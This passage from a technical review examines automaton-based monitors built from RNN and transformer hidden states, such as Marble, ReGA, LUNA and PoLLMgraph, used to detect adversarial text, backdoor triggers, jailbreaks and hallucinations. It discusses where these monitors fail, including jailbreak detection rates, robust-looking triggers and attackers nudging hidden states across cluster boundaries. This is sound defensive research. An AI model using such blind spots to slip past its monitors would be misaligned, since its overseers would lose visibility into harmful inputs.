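An average is a poor estimate if the hidden states it covers behave differently. Du and colleagues give an example with three hidden states in one abstract state. Substitutions for "the", "that" or "this" produce a positive output with probability 2/3 from the first two hidden states and 1/3 from the third. The stored average is 5/9, which is too low for the first two and too high for the third.

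Marble starts with a single abstract state and refines it as follows:

1. For each abstract state and synonym group, calculate the mean squared distance between the stored average and the measured output probabilities.
2. If the distance exceeds a threshold, use k-means to sort the measured probabilities into two clusters.
3. Train a support vector machine to separate the corresponding hidden states, and split the abstract state along the resulting boundary.
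4. Rebuild the model and repeat until no distance exceeds the threshold.

In the example, the distance of 4/81 (about 0.049) exceeds the threshold of 1/27 (about 0.037), so Marble splits the state. K-means puts the first two hidden states in one cluster and the third in the other. If the support vector machine separates the clusters perfectly, the new averages are 2/3 and 1/3 and the error disappears. Du and colleagues state that a split never increases the overall error on the data used to build the model.

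The thresholds in their experiments, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, are harder to interpret because the distance in step 1 cannot exceed 0.5 for a network with two labels. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore never cause a split, yet they report models with thousands of states at that setting. They must have scaled the error differently in the experiments.

### How closely the estimates match measured robustness

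Du and colleagues trained LSTM and GRU networks on short news titles, Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and IMDB film reviews. They used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states to between 16 and 64 numbers. For comparison, they also refined the models with random splits instead of k-means clusters. The table gives averages over three settings for the LSTM networks. The last two columns show the share of transitions in the test texts that were missing from the model.

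| Data | States, Marble | States, random splits | Missing, Marble | Missing, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 823 | 2,264 | 39.9% | 54.2% |
| Comments | 2,211 | 9,267 | 11.1% | 20.2% |
| Film reviews | 8,460 | 48,021 | 21.3% | 45.2% |

Splitting by measured robustness produces smaller models that cover new texts better, but two fifths of the transitions in new titles were still missing from the models. Du and colleagues do not explain what score Marble gives when it has no entry for a state and synonym group. The models are also large, with 3.4 to 4.1 million different transitions for film reviews, compared with about 6.4 million words in all the training reviews.

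On the test texts, the mean squared error was 0.04 to 0.07 for titles, 0.01 for comments and 0.02 to 0.03 for film reviews. With two labels, an error of 0.02 means the probability is typically off by about 10 percentage points. Random splits gave 0.06 to 0.08 for film reviews. Du and colleagues do not report the error of the unrefined model with one abstract state, so we cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from the hidden states rather than from knowing the word alone.

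They also tested whether the scores identify the words that are easiest to attack. In each text, they substituted random synonyms for the word with the lowest or highest estimated robustness and counted how often the network's final answer changed.

| Data | Lowest-scoring word | Random word | Highest-scoring word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
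| Film reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The ranking was right on all three collections, with attacks on the lowest-scoring word succeeding 3.5 to 4.8 times as often as attacks on the highest-scoring word. The low success rate for film reviews may be partly due to their length, about 256 words on average. The scores in the experiments cover only the output right after the replaced word, and that output can change and then recover long before the review ends. Du and colleagues also define a score for the output several words later, but leave its effects to future work.

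Du and colleagues compared Marble on news titles with POPQORN, a method that calculates how far an input can move without changing the network's answer. Attacks on the word POPQORN scored as least robust succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the word it scored as most robust. Marble distinguished the least robust words from the most robust much better, and took 0.03 seconds per title, compared with 52.8 minutes for POPQORN. But POPQORN completed only 42 titles, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may lack statistical significance.

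A more demanding test would compare Marble with trying the synonyms directly. A monitor already has the hidden state before each word, so testing a substitute takes just one extra step of the network. If every word had five synonyms, testing them all would take about five times as much computation as reading the review. Marble took about one second per review, but Du and colleagues do not report how long direct testing takes, so Marble's advantage over it is unproven.

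### Fragile inputs and altered inputs

Marble's scores might still correlate with attacks, since replacing words with random synonyms returned most of Dong and colleagues' TextBugger texts to the correct label. But unaltered reviews can be fragile too, and Du and colleagues did not test whether low scores distinguish attacks from unaltered reviews. Misspelled words would also be a problem, because a synonym table may not contain them.

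For backdoors, the relationship may be reversed. A strong trigger should preserve the target label when other words change, so a triggered sentence could look unusually robust. Sheng and colleagues describe a detector that uses the difference in robustness between poisoned and clean sentences. Marble might rate the trigger itself as perfectly robust, because a meaningless word such as "cf" may have no synonyms to substitute.

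### Choosing the abstract states

Marble chooses its state boundaries according to robustness, the quantity it estimates. DeepStellar's grid ignores robustness, so it can put robust and fragile hidden states in the same cell. Weiss and colleagues split states only to resolve conflicts with a DFA. Two hidden states can produce the same output but differ greatly in how easily a synonym would change it, so the best partition for imitating a network may not be the best one for measuring its robustness.

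Sheng and colleagues say only that the trigger detector's abstract model comes from the hidden states. In RNNRepair, Xie and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the hidden states as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They start with one cluster and add more until the network gives mostly the same output for the hidden states within each. The outputs determine the number of clusters but don't directly set their boundaries. This criterion could fail on a poisoned network, because triggered and ordinary sentences with the same predicted label can share a cluster without making its outputs less uniform.

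The two systems also need different preparation. Marble needs no correct labels or examples of attacks, since it compares the network's outputs with one another. It needs a list of plausible substitutions and many trial runs on the training texts, and its scores apply only to the kinds of change on that list. The trigger detector can run its final test without a list of attacks, but it needs sentences that the owner can trust to be clean. If the owner takes them from the poisoned training data, some may already contain the trigger, and inserting it again would change little.

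## The same method applied to large language models

Marble and the trigger detector both work on LSTM and GRU networks. Large language models now do much of what recurrent networks used to do, but they are transformers and have no single recurrent state. Researchers have adapted the method by treating the vectors a transformer computes for successive tokens (words or pieces of words) as a trace.

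The detection targets have also changed, because a model that writes free text has no single correct label for an attacker to flip. Researchers instead try to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks (harmful requests reworded so that the model complies with them) and hallucinations (false statements in the model's answer).

### Traces in a transformer

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, using a step called attention to mix in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) count 131,072 numbers per token for Llama-7b, which has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each.

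*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes the writing of an answer as a Markov chain, but one with a very large state:

$$(H_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) = f(H_t, y_t), \qquad H_t = (h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest token and $H_t$ contains the vectors from every step so far. This state grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state has a fixed length. A detector that uses only $h_t$ leaves out the rest of $H_t$.

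If two input prefixes lead a recurrent network to exactly the same hidden state, it will process any continuation identically, because the hidden state is its only memory of them. A single vector in a transformer does not hold everything the model can use from earlier in the prompt. Suppose one prompt opens with an instruction to answer in French and another does not. Halfway through, the two might have nearly the same vector at the word "the", but later tokens can still draw on the instruction through attention. The same abstract state can therefore lead to different next states, however fine the partition is, even if the analyst also records the tokens.

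The rest of the procedure carries over. Attention puts some information about the earlier text into every vector, so single vectors may be enough to separate harmful texts from safe ones. A detector needs only this separation, not a faithful copy of the model.

### How ReGA builds its model

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, use such traces to flag harmful requests and answers. They keep only the part of each vector that they expect to relate to safety, which lets them work with a few dozen abstract states. By default, they build the model as follows:

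1. Take 256 harmless requests and 256 harmless conversations from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Add 64 harmful requests and 64 harmful conversations from AdvBench, in which the answers comply with the requests.
2. Run these 640 texts through the language model and record the vectors from its middle layer.
3. Find the eight main directions of these vectors by principal component analysis, and reduce each vector to its eight coordinates along them.
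4. Group the results into 32 clusters with k-means.
5. Score each cluster by the share of its texts that are safe.
6. Follow the safe texts token by token, count the moves between clusters, and turn the counts into a Markov chain.

They chose the middle layer because early layers mostly represent simple features of the text, and in the last layers, whether the model will refuse may already be determined. The choice can matter a lot. For requests to Llama 2, the AUROC was 99.6% at the middle layer and 50% a quarter of the way through the model's layers.

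Principal component analysis doesn't use the safe or harmful labels, so the eight directions relate to safety only if safety is one of the main differences among the 640 texts. They could also reflect other differences between the two collections, such as length or style. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe them as the directions that best distinguish safe from harmful texts.

To score a text of $l$ tokens, ReGA uses the last $m$ abstract states $\bar{s}$ of its trace:

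$$p(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} u(\bar{s}_{l-k}) + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} T(\bar{s}_{l-k}, \bar{s}_{l-k+1})$$

The first sum adds the safe shares $u$ of the states, and the second adds the probabilities $T$ of the transitions between them. With the default $m = 3$, there are three states and two transitions, so the highest possible score is 5. ReGA raises a warning if the score falls below a threshold. For a conversation, it uses the lower of the scores for the request alone and for the request with its answer.

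Wei and colleagues suggest two thresholds. One gives the highest accuracy on the 640 texts. The other is the lowest score among the safe texts in that set, which should keep false alarms rare.

The state scores are coarse. A cluster contains 20 of the 640 texts on average, so a single text can shift its score by five percentage points. Since 80% of the texts are safe, a cluster unrelated to safety would score about 0.8. The transition scores are also hard to interpret, because a normal move can have a low probability. If safe texts move from one state to ten others equally often, each move has a probability of only 0.1.

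In four examples for the Vicuna model, Wei and colleagues use five states instead of three, with a threshold of 5.34:

| Request | State score | Transition score | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script to exploit software vulnerabilities | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | unsafe |
| Tips for staying healthy | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | safe |
| A harmful request disguised as a game | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | unsafe |
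| How to sing without drawing attention | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | safe |

The first request stays for three tokens in a state with a safe share of 0.92, then moves to one with a share of 0.12. That transition has a probability of 0.01 among safe texts. The request about singing also makes two rare transitions, but it stays in states with high safe shares and passes. The state score alone would separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones here, but the transition score would not, because the request for a script has a higher transition score than the request about singing.

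### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They first used another 1,000 texts each from Alpaca and AdvBench, on which the average AUROC was 97.5% for requests and 98.5% for conversations. They then tried other collections of harmful texts, and finally four kinds of jailbreak. None of the 640 texts used to build ReGA's model was a jailbreak. The last two columns give the share of texts caught at the threshold chosen for accuracy.

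| Language model | AUROC, requests | Other harmful texts caught | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.3% | 94% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 99.6% | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen | 99.8% | 100% | 46% |
| Mistral | 99.8% | 92% | 40% |
| Koala | 89.0% | 53% | 7% |
| Baichuan | 98.5% | 91% | 18% |
| Average | 97.5% | 87% | 35% |

The first test was probably easy, since two directions and eight clusters were enough for an AUROC of 98.8% on Vicuna. A detector could also have done well on it by telling Alpaca's style from AdvBench's. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the second test ReGA still caught 87% of harmful texts from other sources. It flagged about 3% of ordinary requests and conversations from four further collections. Wei and colleagues don't report a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, apart from the one about singing.

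ReGA's detection rate also varied with the kind of harm. On a collection that sorts harmful requests by subject, it caught 72% of requests for hate speech but only 47% of requests for help with crimes and 36% of requests for advice that needs a qualified professional.

Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent to the altered recordings and reviews used to test the earlier detectors, and ReGA missed about two thirds of them. It caught 40% of the requests disguised with technical terms, 40% of those with misspellings and 48% of those with role-playing or appeals to authority. On WildJailbreak, a varied collection of more complex attacks, it caught 14%. Even on Qwen, where the first AUROC was almost perfect, it caught only 17% of the WildJailbreak prompts. With the threshold meant to avoid false alarms, the average detection rate over all four kinds of jailbreak fell from 35% to 27%.

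Wei and colleagues conclude that ReGA detects jailbreaks "to a notable extent", but also call its performance on WildJailbreak relatively weak. They modelled transitions using only safe texts, because they expected harmful inputs to make unusual transitions. This should work particularly well on jailbreaks, which are often oddly worded, but the low detection rates suggest that many of them move through familiar states in familiar ways, at least in the last three tokens, the only ones ReGA scores by default. As with DeepStellar and the film-review detector, nobody appears to have tested ReGA against an attacker who knows how it works.

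### LUNA and improbable transitions

ReGA followed two earlier attempts to build such models for language models. In the first, LUNA, Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings. They grouped the vectors with k-means, a Gaussian mixture or a grid like DeepStellar's, and connected the groups with a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model.

Song and colleagues tested whether improbable transitions reveal unusual inputs, a question DeepStellar's detection results had left open. In two tests, they scored each input by the average probability of the transitions in its trace. The first used 873 original film-review sentences from SST-2 and 8,730 rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English, which served as out-of-distribution inputs. The second used sentences that attackers had altered to mislead a language model. In a third test, on false answers to questions, they scored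 each state instead, using the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it.

| Test | Language model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 55% | 65% |
| Changed style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 63% | 85% |
| Altered sentences | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 59% | 83% |
| Altered sentences | Llama2-7b | 51% | 62% | 80% |
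| False answers | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 67% | 71% |
| False answers | Llama2-7b | 33% | 64% | 69% |

For a typical setting, transition probabilities were only slightly better than guessing. Even the means overstate performance, because they cover only settings in which the transition probabilities of normal and abnormal texts differed significantly. This excluded about half the settings in the first two tests. As with DeepStellar's grids, the best results come from trying many settings and picking those with the highest AUROC.

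Song and colleagues therefore looked for ways to judge an abstract model before using it. They calculated 12 measures for each model and checked how closely these followed the AUROC across settings. Six describe the model itself:

- how much it reduces the number of states and transitions
- how many states and transitions in new texts are missing from it
- how easily a small change to a vector moves it to another state
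- how many states it can never leave
- how well it fits the training traces, which they call perplexity
- how its long-run behaviour compares with a balance between predictable and random

The other six describe the scores attached to the states or transitions, including how accurate the scores are and how they change along a trace.

The accuracy of the scores correlated most strongly with the AUROC, at 0.81 to 1.00 in ten combinations of task and language model. This is unsurprising, since a model with accurate scores is almost by definition a good detector. Perplexity had correlations of 0.37 to 0.90 in nine of the ten. The measure of missing states and transitions, which an owner could easily calculate, correlated positively with the AUROC in some tasks and negatively in others.

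They also used four of the measures to select settings for detecting false answers and faulty code. On all four coding tasks, this picked a setting with the highest AUROC. However, they had chosen these measures because the measures correlated with AUROC on the same tasks, so finding out whether the selection works in general would require repeating it on new tasks.

For altered sentences, the five best settings on each language model all used grids, some with a nominal 10 billion cells, but clusters were often better for faulty code. In every task, the five best settings used a Markov chain rather than a hidden Markov model.

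### PoLLMgraph and false statements

Zhu, who had also worked on LUNA, then focused on hallucinations with Chen and other colleagues. *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents their method, PoLLMgraph, which takes the trace of the model's answer and groups its vectors with either a grid or a Gaussian mixture.

Their simpler version estimates two sets of transition probabilities, one from true answers and one from false answers. For an answer with abstract trace $o_1, \ldots, o_n$, the probability of the label $y$ (true or false) follows from Bayes' theorem:

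$$\Pr(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\Pr(o_1 \mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t \mid o_{t-1}, y)$$

Suppose true and false answers are equally common and both begin in state A half the time. The move from A to B has a probability of 0.2 in true answers and 0.6 in false ones. An answer with the trace A B is then three times as likely to be false as true, so it has a 75% chance of being false. Comparing the two probabilities makes better use of labelled data than a chain built from safe texts alone, because a move can count as evidence for either label. The owner needs examples of both kinds, but Zhu and colleagues found that the method worked well with fewer than 100 labelled answers.

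The second version is a hidden Markov model. It adds a layer of latent, or unobserved, states, each of which produces the observed abstract states with certain probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC over four language models with 13 billion parameters. TruthfulQA and HaluEval are question sets used to test for false answers. The first row shows the best of three classifiers that each take one vector from the answer as input and were trained on the same labelled examples.

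| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one vector | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Markov chain, grid | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Markov chain, Gaussian mixture | 72.3% | 65.0% |
| Hidden Markov model, grid | 85.3% | 72.5% |
| Hidden Markov model, Gaussian mixture | 85.3% | 72.3% |

The Gaussian mixture improved the Markov chain by about five points on TruthfulQA and made almost no difference elsewhere. The large gain came from the hidden Markov model, although LUNA's best settings had all used plain Markov chains.

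Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to the transitions between states. Their formulas point to a different explanation for the best ones. They fit the hidden Markov model with transitions, but for prediction they assume that each latent state depends only on the label and no longer on the state before it. With this assumption, their formula simplifies to

$$\Pr(y \mid o_{1:n}) \propto \Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{s}\Pr(s \mid y)\Pr(o_t \mid s)$$

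where $s$ runs over the latent states. Every token now contributes separately, and shuffling the tokens' states would not change the result. Transitions still influence which latent states the model learns, but the final prediction depends only on how often the answer visits each abstract state. On TruthfulQA, this predictor beat the Markov chain, which does take account of order, by at least 13 points.

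The hidden Markov model with a Gaussian mixture had a smaller lead when Zhu and colleagues trained the methods on HaluEval and tested them on an unfamiliar dataset, TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 75% on Alpaca and 74% on Llama 2, compared with 72% and 71% for the corresponding Markov chain and 63% and 62% for the best classifier that used a single vector.

### Classifiers that use no automaton

A classifier can also learn directly from the hidden vectors, without abstract states or transitions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues do this in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) with a detector named AbnorDetector. They compare the average vectors of normal and abnormal inputs in each layer and select the layers where these differ most. They then train a small neural network on the last token's vectors from these layers to tell the two kinds of input apart, using a separate classifier for each threat.

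The detector's reported average accuracy is 97.4% for jailbreaks, 82.7% for hallucinations and 92.0% for backdoors. One version receives only the number of strongly active values in each selected layer, which can be as few as 32 numbers on Llama 2, a model with 32 blocks of layers. This version still caught at least 98% of each of four kinds of jailbreak, and it flagged 1% of normal requests.

These figures look far better than ReGA's 35%, but AbnorDetector had a much easier task. Its training data contained 100 examples of each of the four kinds of jailbreak in the test, whereas ReGA's contained none. All the normal requests in the jailbreak test also came from one collection, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that collection's style. Zhou and colleagues state that AbnorDetector remains effective against novel attacks. They compare it with a different existing detector for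 each threat, none of which uses an automaton.

Wei and colleagues compared ReGA with four other methods: a classifier trained on hidden vectors from the same 640 texts, a general-purpose Markov chain in the style of LUNA, a filter that flags text to which the language model assigns low probability, and the language model itself, prompted to judge each request. The table gives averages over the six language models.

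| Method | Harmful requests caught (HarmBench) | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 3% |
| Classifier on hidden vectors | 56% | 1% |
| Language model as judge | 50% | 36% |
| General-purpose Markov chain | 21% | 13% |
| Surprise filter | 4% | 11% |

ReGA was also about 290 times faster than the language model used as a judge, taking 0.01 seconds per request. With the stricter of its two thresholds, ReGA flagged 2% of ordinary requests and still caught 74% of harmful ones, so its lead over the classifier is not merely due to a looser threshold.

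Wei and colleagues attribute this lead to the classifier's inability to model transitions. But the classifier also read only one vector per text, while ReGA read the last three, and it had to learn from full-length vectors with few examples, while ReGA had reduced them to eight numbers. On Mistral, the classifier caught slightly more harmful requests than ReGA did. The general-purpose chain models transitions but did much worse than the classifier, so the choice of states and their scores must account for much of ReGA's success.

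### What do the transitions add?

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Wei and colleagues scored requests using states alone, transitions alone, and both. The figures are AUROC values.

| Language model | States | Transitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 93.2% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama 2 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen | 100.0% | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral | 91.4% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
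| Koala | 79.8% | 69.3% | 89.0% |
| Baichuan | 93.3% | 85.3% | 98.5% |
| Average | 92.0% | 86.5% | 97.5% |

The paper reports that the combined score is consistently better than either part. This holds for five of the six models, but on Qwen the states alone did slightly better for requests and equally well for conversations. Adding the transitions raised the AUROC by 5.5 points on average, which would be a substantial contribution.

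The paper describes the separate figures as averages over the tracked states and transitions, which may mean that an AUROC was calculated for each of the three states and then averaged. In that case, the first column shows the performance of a typical single state, while the last column shows the performance of the summed scores from three states and two transitions. Adding several noisy scores usually gives a better ranking than any one of them. If three scores were independent and normally distributed, each with an AUROC of 92%, their sum would reach about 99% without any transitions. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could explain part of the 5.5-point difference.

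Five runs of k-means on Vicuna gave AUROC values from 96.5% to 100%, so small differences on a single model may also be due to chance. More importantly, Wei and colleagues did not repeat this test on jailbreaks, where ReGA most needs improvement and unusual transitions should be most useful.

None of these four studies isolates the value of the transition model. LUNA's results for altered text show that transition probabilities carry some information, but not whether they add anything to what the states provide. PoLLMgraph's Markov chain beat classifiers that used one vector, but it used the whole answer, so its advantage may have come from the extra tokens rather than their order. A fair test would use the same vectors, clusters and labelled examples to compare a detector given only how often a text visits each state with one also given the order of the visits. If shuffling the states in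 each trace before training and testing made no difference to detection, the transitions would be unnecessary.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) examines how much the hidden vectors themselves add to the prediction of errors by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one task, the model's responses name known attack techniques or software weaknesses, and the analysis averages the vectors of all the tokens in these names. In the other, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and the analysis uses only the vector of the answer letter. Both methods discard the order of the vectors, so the results can't show what a transition model would add.

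### From hidden vectors to actions

*ProbGuard* (2025) also uses a Markov chain, this time for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Each state in the chain is a list of yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation rather than a hidden vector. For an agent in a kitchen, these facts might include whether the stove is on and whether anyone is present. The method counts the transitions between states in recorded runs, leaves out those that are impossible in the setting, and uses the resulting chain to predict whether the agent is heading for an unsafe state.

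*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) applies automata learning to agents' strategies and uses a language model to guide the abstraction. Tappler, a co-author, had earlier studied with Muškardin how the hidden states of recurrent networks relate to the states of known automata.

A person can read a state such as "stove on, nobody present" directly, whereas Wei and colleagues concede that the meaning of ReGA's clusters may not be clear. A monitor of this kind also doesn't need the model's internal vectors, so it could supervise a model available only through an online service. However, it cannot detect a manipulated input until the input has affected what the agent does.

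## What the detectors assume about clusters, and how each assumption can fail

Detectors built on groups of hidden states rely on some or all of four assumptions: that nearby hidden states behave alike, that the current abstract state is enough to predict the next one, that normal inputs keep returning to the same abstract states, and that attacks lead to different ones.

### Hidden states that lie close together behave alike

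Take a network with a single hidden number which, as long as its inputs are zero, changes at each step by

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$$

Two hidden states in the same cluster can move far apart when the recurrent weight of the toy Elman network described at the start is raised from 0.5 to 2. If a grid divides the range from −1 to 1 into three equal cells, 0.01 and −0.01 share the middle cell. Over the next ten steps, the hidden state that starts at 0.01 goes to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, while the one that starts at −0.01 takes the same values with a minus sign.

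If the training inputs enter the middle cell equally often on either side of zero, the Markov chain assigns equal probability to later moves to the upper and lower cells. An attacker who nudges the hidden state from 0.01 to −0.01 can then send it to the wrong cell, while every move in the altered trace looks ordinary.

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raised this objection in 1993, when automaton extraction was only a few years old. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, regardless of the distance between their vectors. Kolen's example is a tanh network with three hidden numbers, which outputs A when the first number is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all of them gave the output B. At the seventh step, they fell on both sides of the boundary between the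 outputs for the first time, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves.

For tanh(2*h*), a single boundary at zero is enough, because positive values stay positive and negative values stay negative. But Kolen argues that smaller cells cannot solve the problem for networks in which small differences keep growing. One of his simpler examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. With three equal cells, 0.1 and 0.2 both start in the lowest cell but move to 0.2 and 0.4, which are in different cells. Narrower cells don't help, because doubling still stretches each one to the width of two cells, so the current cell never determines the next.

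The usual reply is that trained networks need not behave like this, because training may produce stable regions. The function tanh(2*h*) has two, one on each side of zero, starting at a distance of about 0.44. Within each region, differences between hidden states shrink, and near 0.96 they shrink to about a sixth at every step. The hidden state that started at 0.01 enters the upper region after six steps and stays there as long as the inputs are zero. Clusters inside such regions would be safe to use, and only the stretch between the regions would be unsafe.

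Marzouk, whose 2020 thesis defends the clustering hypothesis on these lines, describes stability with a constant $L$ that limits how fast distances can grow:

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two hidden states, and $f$ is the network's update for a given input symbol. If $L$ is small, hidden states in the same cluster stay close after reading the same symbol. But if $L$ is below 1, all hidden states converge and the network eventually loses all information about what it has read, so the extracted automaton shrinks to a single state. To retain information, a network has to draw hidden states together within each region while keeping the regions apart.

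Marzouk conjectures that finite automata are good approximations of networks with small weights, and shows that for one type of network $L$ is at most the square root of the sum of the squared recurrent weights. This bound is too loose to certify a large network. If the recurrent weights copy 512 hidden numbers to the next step, distances don't grow, but the formula gives a bound of 22.6.

The experimental evidence for stable regions comes mostly from small regular languages. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, including strings up to 1,000 symbols long. This would be surprising if small errors in the hidden state kept growing. Wang and colleagues tested Kolen's concern by starting second-order networks from ten random hidden states and extracting DFAs with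 3 to 15 clusters, for 130 trials per grammar. The starting state strongly affected the DFA's accuracy when there were few clusters, but its effect was negligible when there were enough. On average, they recovered exactly the right DFA in 75% of trials, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Some failures were unavoidable, since grammar 3 needs five states and 20 of its trials had only three or four clusters.

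This answers Kolen only in part. Wang and colleagues keep only the most frequent move for each cluster and symbol, so a few hidden states that diverge from their neighbours do not affect the DFA. An attacker would look for those states. Also, for grammars 5 and 6, only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks ever yielded a correct DFA, while most of the detectors monitor LSTM or GRU networks. The LSTM and GRU failures may reflect problems with learning more than with clusters, though. When Dong and colleagues trained LSTM and GRU networks on these two grammars, the networks classified only 64% to 75% of test strings correctly.

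Another response is to make the network form clusters. Das and Mozer's design, DOLCE, combines training with a clustering step. They assume that the task needs a finite set of states and that the hidden state is one of these plus noise from inaccurate weights. Kolen accepts that the network's inner dynamics may not matter to someone who wants only the automaton and will discard the network. But the owner of a detector keeps the network running, so its dynamics matter.

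### The current abstract state is enough to predict the next

A Markov chain does not record how the network reached its current abstract state. This can matter even if the clusters are perfect. Suppose a network has learned grammar 5 and has exactly one cluster for each of the four combinations of odd and even counts of 0s and 1s. Suppose also that all training strings alternate, half starting with 0 (0101…) and half with 1 (1010…). Strings that start with 0 take the network from "both even" to "odd 0s", "both odd", "odd 1s" and back to "both even". Strings that start with 1 take it through the same states in the opposite direction.

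The network therefore reaches "both odd" by two routes. If it came from "odd 0s", it always continues to "odd 1s", and if it came from "odd 1s", it always continues to "odd 0s". The chain combines the two cases and gives each move a probability of 1/2. The string 011 goes from "odd 0s" to "both odd" and straight back. No training string did this, but the chain gives the return the same probability as the normal continuation.

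The same error can cause false alarms. If 95% of the training strings start with 0, the chain assigns a probability of only 0.05 to the move from "both odd" to "odd 0s", although strings that start with 1 always make that move. An ordinary string that starts with 1 will therefore look suspicious.

In this example the Markov chain is inaccurate because the next hidden state depends on the next symbol, and the chain doesn't model how symbols follow one another. Words and speech sounds also depend on what came well before them, so better clusters alone would not make a Markov chain accurate for text or speech. Imperfect clusters add to the error because hidden states reached through different inputs can lie in different parts of one cluster and lead to different next states on the same symbol. AAlergia can correct some of this by splitting a cluster according to its history.

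A simpler repair is to use pairs of consecutive abstract states as the states of the chain. This would separate "both odd after odd 0s" from "both odd after odd 1s", and the string 011 would stand out. However, each state would have fewer observations. On DeepStellar's (3,10) grid for speech, the 595 visited cells would become 13,643 observed pairs, each with on average one twenty-third as many observations.

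For some tasks, no fixed amount of history is enough. Wiles, Blair and Bodén accept in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent the states of a DFA as regions, but show that they can also learn languages that no DFA can recognize. A standard example is a run of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s. If an analyst groups the hidden states after one through eleven *a*s into ten clusters, at least two of those states must share a cluster, although different numbers of *b*s have to follow them.

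On a real computer, the numbers in a network's hidden state have limited precision, so the network has finitely many hidden states. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that under this restriction GRU networks are no more powerful than DFAs. This is little help in practice, because a hidden state of just eight 32-bit numbers can take about $10^{77}$ values. Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove that, for a general class of recurrent language models with unlimited precision, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a given probabilistic automaton are equivalent. An owner can test an extracted model on many inputs, but shouldn't expect a general procedure that certifies that it matches the network.

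The choice of cells can even change what kind of model the traces seem to require. Kolen imagines a white dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who checks at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of *r* followed by runs of *l* of nearly the same length. Across wheels of all speeds, the records form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognize, because the length of each run depends on the length of the one before. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, the language becomes context-sensitive, a more complex class, even though the wheels turn exactly as before. A model built from abstract states therefore reflects the analyst's partition as well as the network.

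### Normal inputs revisit the same abstract states

To recognise an unusual trace, a detector needs normal traces to have something in common. How much they share depends heavily on the number of cells. Suppose two unrelated traces each visit $v$ different cells out of $N$, all equally likely. On average they share $v^2/N$ cells, so together they visit $2v - v^2/N$. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore roughly

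$$\frac{v^2/N}{2v - v^2/N} = \frac{v}{2N - v}$$

For $v = 50$, this gives:

| Cells, $N$ | Cells shared on average | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

With 50 cells, every trace visits all of them, so an attack and a normal input look identical. With 10,000 cells, about 78% of pairs of traces share no cell and get a score of zero. A detector can't rank inputs with tied scores, which is probably why DeepStellar did no better than chance on its finest speech grids.

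The detector relies on related traces overlapping more than unrelated ones, but narrow cells also remove this difference. Suppose two hidden states differ by 5% of the range in every direction kept by the principal component analysis. If the cell boundaries fall at random, the chance that they share a cell is $(1 - 0.05m)^k$ for a grid with $k$ directions and $m$ intervals in each direction, up to $m = 20$. The chance is 42% on a (3,5) grid, 12.5% on a (3,10) grid and 1.6% on a (6,10) grid. On a (3,40) grid it is zero, because each interval covers only 2.5% of the range. This fits DeepStellar's speech results, which were better on the (6,10) grid than on the (3,40) grid.

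Real hidden states don't spread evenly, which helps the detector. Du and colleagues checked which cells 100 ordinary recordings visited and what share of the training data's hidden states lay in those cells. On the (3,10) grid, the recordings visited 68% of the known cells, but these held 99.7% of the hidden states. The unvisited cells were nearly empty, so new recordings mostly stayed in cells that were common in training. On the (6,10) grid, the visited cells held 81% of the hidden states. On the (6,20) grid they held only 23%, so even 100 recordings together missed the cells containing most of the network's normal hidden states.

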